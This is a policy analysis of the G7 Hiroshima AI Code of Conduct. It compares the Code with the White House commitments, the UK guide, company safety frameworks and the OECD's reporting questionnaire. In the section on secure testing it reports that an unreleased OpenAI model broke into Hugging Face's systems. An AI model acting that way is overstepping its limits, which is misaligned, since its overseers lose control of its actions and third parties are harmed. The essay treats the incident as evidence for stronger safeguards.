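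Canada's ministry, ISED, heard from 92 respondents between early August and mid-September, including businesses of all sizes, academics and civil society organisations, according to its *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct*. The G7 Code would have been stricter if it had adopted one Canadian measure, which asked developers of publicly available systems to use several lines of defence, including third-party audits before release. The G7 Code calls for independent external testing, which is related but narrower, since an auditor can also examine whether a company follows its own procedures.

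The history of Action 5 bears on what the Code means by a "risk management framework". The G7 ministers proposed risk-management plans on 7 September, twelve days before Anthropic published its policy. The later wording resembles that of Canada's code, which deals with the ordinary management of a firm's risks, including assigned duties and trained staff. A company can have all of these without specifying an AI capability that would make it halt its work.

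### What the G7 added

Some of the new subjects go back to the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, two months before the White House announcement. Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that the leaders suggested their working group discuss intellectual property, transparency and disinformation. The OECD then sent the member governments a questionnaire, and its *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) presents the answers, which helped to structure the discussions. In their September statement, the G7 ministers listed transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, security and safety among the members' main concerns.

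The Code clearly covers most of these subjects. Its risk list includes disinformation under threats to democratic values, and Action 11 deals only with intellectual property and personal data. The G7 also linked Action 9 to the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets on matters such as poverty, health and climate. It included respect for the rule of law and human rights in the preamble, as the OECD had done in its own principles.

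The chain-reaction item does not appear in the White House commitments, the OECD principles, the Canadian code or the October draft. It is also hard to classify, because it describes how far damage might spread, while the other items describe something a model might do. It would include a failure in software that many hospitals or banks share, as well as a cyberattack on a power grid, which the list already covers twice.

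With these additions, the Code covers much more than the companies had promised in July. Developers can test models on some of the added subjects, such as whether a model leaks personal data. Measuring a model's effect on democratic values before release would be much harder, and the G7 does not suggest how to do it.

### What the G7 left out

On 27 October, three days before the Code appeared, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gave the most detailed official account of capability thresholds. The UK, a G7 member, was about to host a summit on AI safety and had asked leading companies in September to publish their safety policies. It requested information in nine areas, listing "responsible capability scaling" first, and published the companies' answers together with this guide.

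The guide covers nine processes. Companies had already committed to six of them in July, according to the UK Government. The three new processes are monitoring for misuse, controls on training data, and capability scaling.

Capability scaling works much like a frontier safety framework, and includes preparing to pause if a model reaches a threshold too early. The UK added an assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The thresholds should be precise enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. The UK also suggested lower warning thresholds, to keep companies from overshooting the main ones, and wanted companies to tell governments when a model crossed a threshold. It acknowledged that tests fixed in advance would not catch every danger.

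This was stricter than existing practice. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared Anthropic's first policy with the British guidance. They praised Anthropic's commitment to pause but found its thresholds too high and too vague. Anthropic had tentatively set one threshold at the point where AI would pose as much risk of misuse in a field as everything else combined. They cite research that puts the risk of a biological catastrophe without AI at about 1 in 100 a year, so AI could add almost another 1 in 100 before a model reached the threshold. In a survey of other industries, the highest tolerated risk of an event that kills at least 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. Anthropic's threshold would be a hundred times higher than the most lenient of these limits. The estimates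 are rough, and the researchers call their own proposals very early, but the gap shows that a government could ask for much more than a company had offered.

None of this is in the Code. The G7 almost certainly knew of it, since the Code and the British guide share several expressions, including tests at "several checkpoints", "offensive cyber capabilities" and a "vulnerability management process". Officials wrote the documents in the same weeks and one government worked on both, so either document could have borrowed from the other.

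The G7 gave no reason for the omission, but there are plausible ones. The UK regarded capability scaling as suitable only for a very small number of companies, and the G7 was writing for a broader group. The idea was also very new. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* called it "a new framework" that several companies were already putting into action, although only Anthropic had published a full policy of this kind. The ministers had drawn up most of the Code's headings before that policy existed. Even the UK presented its guide as a menu of measures and did not ask companies to adopt any particular combination.

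Training data are a clearer case, because the G7 had the idea in its draft and took it out. The eleventh principle of the October draft was headed "Implement appropriate data input controls and audits", the same phrase the UK used. The G7 wanted safeguards for personal data, copyrighted material and "other data which could result in harmful model capabilities". The British guide explains that the purpose is to find and remove material that would make a model more dangerous. Action 11 of the final Code covers privacy, intellectual property, data quality and bias, but leaves out audits and harmful capabilities.

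### Did the companies write the Code?

A critic could argue from the shared wording that the companies wrote their own rules and the G7 adopted them. Inflection AI, one of the seven original signatories of the White House commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the Code "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House in July", and extends them from the United States to the rest of the world. The company reproduced all eleven actions and supported every one.

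Shared wording shows that one document descends from another, but not who wrote the first one. The White House published the commitments as something it had "secured" from the companies, and it is not clear from the text which side proposed which sentence. The commitments' wording most likely entered the Code through the American government, a G7 member that had announced in July that it wanted an international code. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) also emphasise governments, writing in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that the Code "builds upon and aligns closely with existing policies across G7 members". The passages from the OECD and Canada support this view, although industry had a part in those as well. The expert group behind the OECD principles had more than fifty members, some of them from companies.

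The dates also weaken the critic's argument. No company had issued a frontier safety framework when the ministers published their ten principles, and OpenAI's came out after the Code. The G7 left out capability thresholds, the part of today's risk management that developers and METR had most clearly worked out for themselves.

A weaker version of the charge is true. The companies had agreed to much of the Code's language before the G7 adopted it, so supporting the Code committed them to little that was new. A company that had signed the July commitments had already agreed to some form of eight of the Code's eleven actions. For those eight, the July commitments are a better first comparison than Anthropic's policy for checking whether the Code was diluted.

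## How does the Code handle finding and reducing risks across the lifecycle?

Three of the Code's eleven actions deal with finding and reducing risks in AI systems. Action 1 covers testing a system and addressing what the tests reveal, Action 2 covers monitoring it after release, and Action 6 covers protecting it from intruders and disloyal insiders. Together they apply to a system from its training data to its daily use.

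### From training to daily use

Under Action 1, developers should look for risks throughout development, before release and while the system is in use. The G7 relies mainly on testing for this. It wants developers to use independent outside testers as well as their own, and to combine several methods, though it names only red-teaming. They should test at "several checkpoints", especially before release. The G7 doesn't say what should prompt a checkpoint, so testing three times in two years satisfies the wording as well as testing every month.

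Under the Code, developers should also test in "secure environments". The need for this became clearer in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It also began to isolate untrusted code more strictly, so that one compromised service could not by itself provide access to the internet, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The G7 had recognized the need for secure testing almost three years earlier, but developers could not have derived these controls from the phrase "secure environments" alone.

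A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability without showing where the ability came from. Under the Code, developers should therefore "seek to enable traceability" for datasets, processes and decisions. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, a commentary on the principle behind this guidance, explains that the records should describe the data, for instance their sources and how developers cleaned them, but need not contain the data. If a model has dangerous knowledge of a pathogen, engineers can use such records to look for the source and leave it out of the next model's training data.

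Under the Code, developers should respond to the risks they find with "appropriate mitigation". The G7 gives no examples, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting who may use it, and does not mention withdrawing a system. By contrast, the OECD's current principle calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm.

Under Action 2, developers should monitor their systems after release for weaknesses, incidents, new risks and misuse, and act on what they find. The G7 also encourages them to keep records of the incidents people report. It doesn't settle when the monitoring should begin. The heading reads "after deployment including placement on the market", which implies that deployment is broader than selling a product and might include a laboratory's use of its own model. This matters because a model can do damage before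 anyone sells it, as the breach at Hugging Face shows. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and sets out safeguards for each. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI itself did not monitor all the training and other runs in which its models used tools.

Action 6 is the most concrete of the three. Developers should keep model weights in an "appropriately secure environment with limited access", have a process for managing vulnerabilities, and review their security regularly. Their safeguards against insider threats should be at least as strong as those for their most valuable trade secrets. An auditor could check this by, for example, comparing how many employees can copy the weights with how many can open the company's most secret files, though a company that protects its secrets poorly would pass too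 easily.

The G7 wants developers to prevent the "unsanctioned release" of model weights, but it doesn't specify when they should choose not to release weights themselves. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the copies, and the developer can no longer see what people do with them, so most of the monitoring under Action 2 becomes impossible. Testing before such a release therefore has to be better than for a model that stays on the company's own servers. The Code has no specific rule about this, only a general call for proportionate effort.

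### Seven risks without a ranking

Action 1 lists very different kinds of danger, most of which the G7 took from the White House commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 framework offers a way to sort them. OpenAI sets capability thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

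| Risk in Action 1 | Kind | Treatment in OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Severe | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons; the others are under study |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Severe | Thresholds |
| Health and safety, including control of physical systems | Mixed | No category of its own |
| Self-replication and training other models | Severe | Thresholds for AI that improves itself; self-replication is under study |
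| Bias, discrimination and breaches of the law | General | Outside the framework |
| Threats to democracy and human rights, including disinformation | General | Outside the framework |
| Chain reactions affecting a city, field of activity or community | Describes the scale of harm | No category of its own |

Developers can measure bias in thousands of ordinary conversations and keep correcting it after release. But they must test before release whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because a single successful attempt could do irreversible harm. If the Code ranked its risks, developers would know which tests they must finish before anyone uses the system. Without a ranking, a company can assign twenty people to bias and have one person spend an afternoon on biology, and still truthfully say it paid attention to both.

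The Code had good reason to leave the list unranked. Bias and leaks of personal data already hurt people, and they concern many organisations that will never build a model capable of helping with a weapon. If weapons had come first, those organisations might have concluded that the Code was not for them.

The experts who drafted the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, faced the same choice. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give equal weight to others, such as risks to fundamental rights. The less extreme risks may be more likely to harm vulnerable people now, but providers find it harder to calculate the cost of dealing with them. The drafters mostly chose the extreme risks, and the final code says almost nothing about fundamental rights outside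 its provisions on harmful manipulation. Complying with the European code gives companies legal advantages, so its drafters had to decide what to demand. The G7 could avoid this dispute because it demanded so little under any of the seven headings.

Action 1 suggests priorities only where it says organisations should work with others on measures against the listed risks, "in particular systemic risks". The G7 doesn't define systemic risks or say which of the seven listed items are systemic, although the item on chain reactions comes closest to the usual meaning.

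### How much do the words demand?

Most of the Code consists of things organisations "should" do or that the G7 encourages, but in Action 1 "organizations commit to devote attention" to the seven risks. This wording is odd because governments are making a promise on behalf of organisations that have not made it themselves. It is probably left over from the White House commitments, which particular companies had accepted. Although "commit" is the strongest verb in the Code, the duty here is very weak, since anyone who has thought about a risk has devoted attention to it. The commitment in Action 6 to have a process for managing vulnerabilities is more useful, because an outsider can ask to see the process.

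The words "appropriate" and "appropriately" occur twelve times in the three actions. They are often harmless, as in "appropriate measures", which just means suitable ones. In the list of risks, however, "as appropriate" lets a developer decide that a risk does not apply to its system. A company whose model only transcribes speech can sensibly skip nuclear weapons risks, but a company with a general-purpose model could use the same phrase to skip them without having tested anything.

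The G7 also asks organisations to follow all eleven actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". This principle is sound and can require a great deal of a company whose models are dangerous. But developers have to make an effort to find out how large the risks are, so a developer that does little testing will find few risks and can then conclude that it doesn't need to do much.

The term "unreasonable risks" is the closest the G7 comes to saying how safe a system must be. According to the OECD, which used the term first, laws on matters such as consumer protection already identify unreasonable safety risks, and governments must determine how far those laws apply to AI. Consumer law may be enough to judge a robot vacuum cleaner that overheats, but it offers much less guidance on when a chatbot's help with making a nerve agent becomes an unreasonable risk. The G7 meant the Code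 as a stopgap until governments had developed more detailed rules, so developers had to set the standard themselves. The Code also requires only that their tests and safeguards "seek to ensure" that systems do not pose such risks.

### Which systems count as advanced?

The G7 set no cut-off for the "advanced AI systems" the Code covers. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suppose that the governments wanted a definition that could adapt to future systems. They also point out that the definition leaves open which criteria to use, such as the number of calculations in training, the size and quality of the dataset, or the kinds of input and output a model can handle.

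Any of these would have drawbacks. Developers can work out the number of calculations before training begins, but a small model may learn dangerous things from a large one, and better methods get more out of the same computing power. A capability cut-off measures the danger more directly, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the rules on testing apply to it.

The Code sets no cut-off, so organisations decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The first reports on the Code were published in April 2025, and CAIDP lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School among the organisations that submitted them. This openness has spread the Code's vocabulary well beyond the large laboratories. It also allows a developer of a powerful model to decide that others are more advanced. "Most advanced" is a relative term, so read literally it stops applying to a model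 once several better ones exist, even if the older model can still help someone make a weapon. A capability threshold would avoid this problem because it does not depend on how good competitors' models are.

### The nearest thing to a prohibition

One sentence in the preamble sounds firmer than anything in the eleven actions. It says organisations should not build or release advanced systems in ways that weaken democratic values, do particular harm to people or communities, help terrorists, encourage criminal misuse or create substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, and it calls doing so "not acceptable". AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, says in its summary that the G7 text "prohibits" harmful applications.

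That is too strong, since the verb is "should" and the whole document is voluntary. But unlike the actions, the sentence describes an outcome that developers should avoid, whatever procedures they have followed, and it covers development as well as release. On a fair reading, a company that found its model posed a substantial risk of mass death, and released it without trying to reduce the risk, would have violated the Code.

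The company would first have to reach that finding, however, and the G7 doesn't say who decides whether a risk is substantial. It also isn't clear how "substantial" relates to "unreasonable". A surgeon can reasonably take a substantial risk with a patient who would otherwise die. A developer could argue the same about a model that is dangerous but also speeds up the search for vaccines. The sentence rules out such a model if the risk is substantial, while Action 1 might allow it.

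### An example: help for a novice

Suppose a company plans to release a model in six weeks. Its testers ask people with a basic scientific education to complete harmless exercises that resemble the steps of making a known biological weapon. Those who use the model do far better than those who have only a search engine. The table shows what the company would then have to do under the Code and under OpenAI's framework of April 2025. That framework came out eighteen months after the Code, so the comparison shows how two kinds of rule work, not what the G7 removed from an existing rule. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite its framework.

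| Step | Under the Code | Under OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the danger | Devote attention to biological risks, as appropriate | Measure biological abilities in every model the framework covers |
| Test | Internal and independent external tests at several checkpoints | Automated tests before release, on a version that hardly ever refuses; further tests where needed |
| Record | Keep data, processes and decisions traceable | Write a report on the model's capabilities for an internal group of leaders |
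| Interpret the result | No set standard | Decide whether the model gives novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Reduce the risk | Appropriate mitigation | Specific safeguards, with evidence of how well each works |
| Decide on release | No named decision-maker | No release until the company's leadership accepts that the safeguards are sufficient |
| Monitor | Watch for incidents and misuse, and act on them | Review the safeguards if there is evidence that they are failing |
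| Secure the weights | A secure environment with limited access | Controls that meet a set standard, already during development |

Before the test results come in, a company following the Code might do as much as OpenAI, or more. The G7 calls for routine independent external testing, whereas OpenAI promises such testing only if it thinks a model warrants deeper tests and outside testers are available. The G7 also asks companies to keep records of the training data and to examine the same model for bias and threats to privacy.

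Companies can respond differently once they have to interpret the result. One company might postpone the release by three months and build a system that blocks dangerous conversations. Another might add a sentence on weapons to its terms of use and release the model on schedule. Both could say they had taken appropriate measures, commensurate with the risk as they saw it. A critic who had read every internal document could call the second company reckless, but would struggle to show that it had departed from the Code, except by citing the sentence on substantial risks.

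If the second company had adopted OpenAI's framework, it would have broken its own rule. Before releasing a model that has crossed the threshold, the company must list the ways someone could cause the harm, match each with safeguards, and estimate the remaining risk. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI also promises to publish information on its tests, its reasoning and, for a model past the threshold, its safeguards, although it may redact some of this.

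The framework also leaves much to judgement. OpenAI sets certain test scores in advance as warning signs, but the group may weigh all the other evidence before deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is no more exact than keeping it reasonable. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided it admits this publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the competitor. GovAI notes that Anthropic's earlier policies contained a similar exception in a footnote. A threshold does add a default, however. If the responsible people at OpenAI cannot agree, the model stays unreleased, whereas the Code allows an undecided company to go ahead.

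### Was open wording the right choice?

The governments had reasons to keep the wording open. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe how differently the G7 members regulate AI. The EU has a comprehensive law and Canada was preparing one when they wrote, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred lighter rules, often for particular industries. A text with exact duties might have conflicted with some of these systems or failed to win agreement.

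Exact rules also go out of date quickly. Anthropic lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from the last four months of that period. It has dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds. OpenAI has moved them to the dangers it is still studying, partly because much of the necessary knowledge is classified. A company can revise its policy quickly on its own, but the G7 needs seven governments to agree. If the G7 had copied the thresholds of 2023, the Code might now contain some that the companies have since dropped. Its loosely worded list still covers nuclear weapons.

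Thresholds can even discourage honesty. GovAI reports Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. The Code creates no such incentive, because it doesn't tie any finding to a particular response.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa conclude that the Code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They recommend a glossary, references to established risk-management standards, and categories that rank systems by the harm they could do. They would also add to the Code's list of risks, including invented facts, job losses and environmental damage. A longer list would make it even easier to neglect the severe risks, so it would help only if systems were also ranked by potential harm.

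Precise wording also lets readers find and correct mistakes, which they can't do with a phrase as vague as "unreasonable risks." In February 2026, Anthropic described its threshold for automated research in terms of doubling the pace of AI progress. Readers pointed out that this could refer to the abilities of AI systems or merely to the productivity of researchers, and in April the company clarified that it meant the abilities.

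Differences between legal systems justify loose wording on privacy or discrimination much better than on biological weapons, which are equally deadly in every G7 country. The G7 could also have required thresholds without choosing them. It needed only to add a sentence to Action 1 asking each developer to write down, before testing, what result would make it delay a release and who would decide. That sentence would have fit any legal system and contained no number that could become outdated. Companies accepted a similar arrangement in the Seoul commitments only seven months later.

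## What does the Code ask developers to publish?

Three of the Code's eleven actions ask developers to share information with outsiders: transparency reports on their systems (Action 3), what they learn about risks and incidents (Action 4), and their policies for governing AI and managing risks (Action 5).

One discovery can call for all three. Suppose testers get a chatbot to write software that shuts down hospital computers. Customers should be able to read about the weakness in the transparency report. Under Action 4, the developer would describe the method to its competitors, who could try it on their own models, and perhaps to a cybersecurity agency. Anyone could learn from the policy how the company decides whether to sell a model with such a weakness, and the same policy would apply to the next model.

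| | Action 3: transparency report | Action 4: information sharing | Action 5: policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One system | Risks, incidents and attacks on safeguards | The whole organisation |
| Contents | Test results, abilities, limits, effects on society | Evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities, security and safety risks | Processes for managing risks, accountability, privacy |
| Readers | The public, especially deployers and users | Other developers, authorities, civil society and academia; partly the public | The public, with no particular reader in mind |
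| Timing | Every significant new release, with updates | No trigger or deadline | No date, but regular updates |
| What a developer may withhold | No stated exception, but the contents are only examples | Anything it isn't "appropriate" to share; intellectual property | Privacy policies, where publishing them isn't appropriate |

### Reports on a system

The G7 wants transparency reports to contain "meaningful information", such as details of the evaluations, limitations that affect where people should use the system, and red-teaming results on whether the system was fit to leave development. Developers should write the reports clearly enough for deployers and users to interpret the system's output.

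Companies had already promised the White House that they would publish reports with much the same contents. The G7 added the words "for example", so a developer can leave out any of the items and still have published a transparency report. The companies had also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports, while the Code calls for the results of red-teaming and "details" of evaluations, which may not include how the testers worked. If a company reports that its red team found nothing serious, readers need to know how many people did the testing and for how long.

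The G7 also removed an exception. Under the White House text, companies should report on tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", but Action 3 has no such limit. Publishing the exact prompts that made a model plan a biological attack would be irresponsible, so developers have to decide for themselves what to withhold. The UK Government drew a sensible line in its October 2023 guide, which said that companies could publish summary results of these tests but that publishing detailed techniques for bringing out the capabilities might be harmful.

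The G7 doesn't define a "significant" release. The companies had promised reports on public releases, but the G7 left out the word "public", so a release to a few selected customers may count too. A model used only by the developer's own staff probably doesn't count, however powerful it is. The G7 also set no deadline, so a report could appear two months after release, too late to help a hospital that bought the system on the first day.

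*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) compares six government policies with a list of 100 items that developers could disclose. The Code covers 12 of them, seven about the model and five about its use. It covers none about the data, labour and computing power that went into the model. The White House commitments cover seven, and the EU's AI Act, in the version negotiators had agreed by then, covers 30. These counts don't measure safety, since many of the items have little to do with it. More seriously, the paper finds that none of the governments specified how precise a developer's figures should be or how it should report its tests. Two companies can therefore publish scores from the same test that can't be compared fairly because one prompted its model in a more elaborate way.

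### Information for competitors and authorities

Action 4 covers material that may be too sensitive or technical for a public report, such as evidence of dangerous capabilities and of attempts to get around safeguards. Developers should also give "relevant information" to the public, so the sharing isn't purely confidential. They should set up or join bodies that develop shared standards.

The heading begins with "Work towards", and the G7 names no authority to receive the information and doesn't define an incident. The UK Government was more specific, suggesting that companies report near misses as well as actual harm, and include the dates, the people affected, the models involved and how the company could have avoided the incident. It also suggested that companies report the most severe cases to the authorities as soon as possible. But it acknowledged that governments were still working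 out which institutions should receive these reports, so the G7 could hardly have named one for every country.

Action 4 ends with the sentence "Such reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights." The White House commitment on sharing information has no such condition. A company can reasonably refuse to give its training methods to a competitor, but it may also regard its test questions as trade secrets, and other developers may need those to check their own models. The G7 gives no rule for weighing these interests.

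Under the commitments they accepted at Seoul, companies may withhold information about how they carry out those commitments if publishing it would increase risk (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They may also withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would be out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share more detail with trusted parties, such as their home governments. Each company decides for itself what to withhold, but it has to consider the public's interest as well as its own.

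### The organisation's own policy

Under Action 5, organisations should "develop, implement and disclose" policies for AI governance and risk management. In September 2023, the G7 ministers had proposed only that they develop and disclose risk-management plans. Because the Code adds "implement", a company that publishes a policy and then ignores it has not done what the Code calls for. Organisations "are expected to" publish their governance policies and the mechanisms for carrying them out, a fairly firm phrase that the G7 uses nowhere else in the Code.

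The policies should include processes for identifying, assessing, preventing and addressing risks throughout the AI lifecycle where feasible. They should also cover accountability, staff training and privacy, including what happens to users' prompts.

The G7 called for published policies almost seven months before companies promised at Seoul to publish their frameworks. Apart from Anthropic, the leading developers had little of this kind to publish at the time. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues reviewed what six companies had released at the UK's request, and found that Google DeepMind was still preparing its approach to capability scaling and that Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy.

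Readers need information about the organisation as well as about each model. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that documents about a single system often don't show the wider decisions behind it, such as how a company ranks risks. If a transparency report states that a model broke into three of ten practice networks, readers can't tell whether the company considers this dangerous unless its policy sets a level at which it does. The policy alone wouldn't show whether any model had reached that level.

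The G7 did not ask developers to judge a model in the Action 3 report by the standards in the Action 5 policy. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which Stelling and colleagues quote, connected the two. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards when it deployed the model, leaving out sensitive details.

### Two policies that both pass

The G7 doesn't ask developers to include capability thresholds in their policies, say what they will do when a model crosses one, or name the person who decides. The reference to accountability comes closest to asking for a named decision-maker, but an accountability process may include a committee that cannot stop a release. In the Seoul text, by contrast, companies agreed to set thresholds, explain how they chose them and describe what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they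 would not develop or deploy the model.

The Seoul promise is also narrower because it concerns severe risks from frontier AI, whereas policies under Action 5 should address "the range of risks associated with AI systems". A framework that dealt only with weapons could satisfy the Seoul commitments but would fall short of Action 5.

No company has published either of the following policies. They are illustrations of what an imaginary developer of a general-purpose model might write.

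| Illustration 1: a general policy | Illustration 2: a policy with thresholds |
|---|---|
| We develop AI responsibly. Our AI Governance Committee oversees risks at every stage, from design to use. Product teams assess each system for risks to safety, security, fairness and privacy, and take measures in proportion to what they find. We monitor our systems after release and respond promptly to incidents. All staff complete yearly training on this policy, and the committee reviews it every year. Our privacy policy covers personal data, prompts and outputs. | Before each release, and every six months afterwards, outside testers run our model against ten well-defended practice networks. If it breaks into three or more without human help, we hold it back or withdraw it until our filters stop at least 99 of 100 test requests for help with an attack. The head of security decides whether we have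 met this condition and publishes the results within 30 days. Product teams assess all other risks, including bias, at every stage. All staff complete yearly training, and we review this policy every year. Our privacy policy covers personal data, prompts and outputs. |

A company that published and followed either policy would fully satisfy Action 5. Each policy describes how the company finds and reduces risks across the lifecycle, assigns responsibility, covers privacy, and provides for training and updates.

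Suppose the model breaks into four networks, the filters stop 90 of 100 requests, and the company releases the model the next day. Under the second policy, anyone who sees the results can show that the company broke its own rule. The company has also departed from Action 5, because it didn't implement the policy it published. Under the first policy, the company can answer that its committee oversaw the risk and its product team took measures it thought proportionate. A company that publishes a precise policy therefore risks failing Action 5, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the first policy.

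The second policy may not be safe. If each attempt has the same 1 in 100 chance of getting past the filters, an attacker who keeps trying will need 100 attempts on average to succeed. But because the company published a figure, critics can make this calculation and press for a higher one, which they couldn't do with the first policy.

### Is it worth publishing a policy with no set content?

The best argument for Action 5 is that companies otherwise usually say nothing about their AI risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, and they estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledge none. When a company publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it manages its risks well or not at all. If it publishes even a general policy, journalists, customers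 and employees can quote the policy back to the company and see when it retreats. Anthropic's promise to pause was public, so readers noticed when the company withdrew it.

There is also a case for letting companies choose the content. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for regulators to prescribe what every firm must do. They recommend management-based regulation, in which the government requires each firm to study its own risks, write a plan and follow it. As evidence that this has worked elsewhere, they cite research that found less toxic air pollution in American states that required firms to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food-safety planning rules were introduced.

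Those rules were compulsory, however, and Coglianese and Crum don't expect plans to work without oversight. They compare the plans to a dog's leash, which protects others only while a person holds the other end, and they discuss outside audits and giving regulators access to a firm's records. The food-safety plans must also set limits in advance, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and state what the factory will do with a batch that misses them. These limits are much closer to a capability threshold than anything in Action 5, although each factory still writes its own plan.

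Companies that choose what to publish also tend to leave out the most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues found that 85% of the general-purpose AI developers in their sample acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The sample excludes Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not publicly traded at the time, so the figures do not describe the whole frontier industry. The researchers also found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported some measure against AI risks but, like the first imaginary policy, rarely connected it to a particular risk.

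Social media platforms have already tried open-ended reporting. Bommasani and colleagues recount that Google began publishing figures on government requests in 2010, and that 88 technology companies had published transparency reports by 2021. The platforms largely decided what to count and how, so readers could not easily compare their reports, and new voluntary reporting has since declined steeply. The European Union later prescribed the contents by law. X, formerly Twitter, then had to disclose figures it probably would not have volunteered: it had over 2,000 content moderators whose main language was English, and at most two each for Dutch, Italian, Polish and several other languages.

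Defenders of the Code can point to climate reporting, which began with loose voluntary disclosure, moved to a common framework in 2017 and later became compulsory in some countries. According to Saeri and colleagues, listed British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors once they had to report them. Voluntary reports may well have helped lead to the compulsory rule. But the cut came only after reporting was compulsory, and companies can all measure emissions in tonnes, while AI risk has no such unit. Bogen and colleagues, who support public reporting, also doubt that it can ensure good risk management on its own.

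Publishing a policy is therefore better than silence, but the evidence gives little reason to think that companies become more careful when they can choose what the policy contains. The G7 could have set the headings and let companies decide what to write under them. Set headings help readers compare companies. The 42 practices in the British guide were optional, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues could use them to score the six companies, from 82% for Anthropic to 48% for Meta. The review was quick and relied on judgement, but anyone who disagrees can change the scores in a public spreadsheet. The scoring also led the reviewers to suspect that the UK had worded one practice, conducting safety research, too vaguely, because all six companies met it.

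Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies that don't want to answer should keep the heading in the report, make clear that the information is missing and, where possible, explain why. Applying this rule to Action 5 would have created little extra work for developers. The first imaginary company could have kept its policy word for word, but it would have had to add a line headed "Capability thresholds" with "none" beside it.

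## How did the OECD turn the Code into a questionnaire in 2025?

In February 2025, the OECD opened a questionnaire that gave organisations a common set of headings for describing how they follow the Code. A company could still choose what to write, but readers would now notice if it skipped a subject. The headings did not include capability thresholds.

### The task force and the pilot

At their summit in Apulia in June 2024, the G7 leaders repeated their ministers' call for a monitoring tool. A working group of G7 officials oversaw the drafting, with support from the OECD and advice from a task force. The OECD names 17 members of the task force in *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Fourteen were companies or parts of companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NEC, NTT, OpenAI and OpenText. The other three were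 the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the French measurement laboratory LNE, and SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management.

Developers know best which questions they can answer, but the people who would read the answers had less say because the task force included no consumer group, trade union or human rights organisation. Bogen and colleagues found that, by January 2026, fewer than half of the 17 that had advised on the questions had submitted a report.

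The pilot began on 9 July 2024 according to the G7's overview, which the UK government published, but on 19 July according to the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). The 20 participants included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and consulting firms that audit AI. None came from France or from Italy, which held the G7 presidency that year. The G7 members kept individual answers confidential to encourage candour. The OECD published only a summary of what participants wanted, so outsiders can't tell which participant asked for what.

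| Request | Organisations, out of 20 | What version 1 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Merge repetitive questions | 14 | 39 numbered questions instead of 53 |
| Allow bullet points or hyperlinks | 13 | Organisations may link to other documents |
| Give clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 | No word limits or model answers |
| Explain terms such as "advanced AI systems" and "unreasonable risks" | 9 | No definitions in the questionnaire |
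| Align better with other voluntary schemes, such as the Seoul and White House commitments | 6 | No mention of either |
| Explain how the OECD will use and share the answers | 6 | Publication in full |

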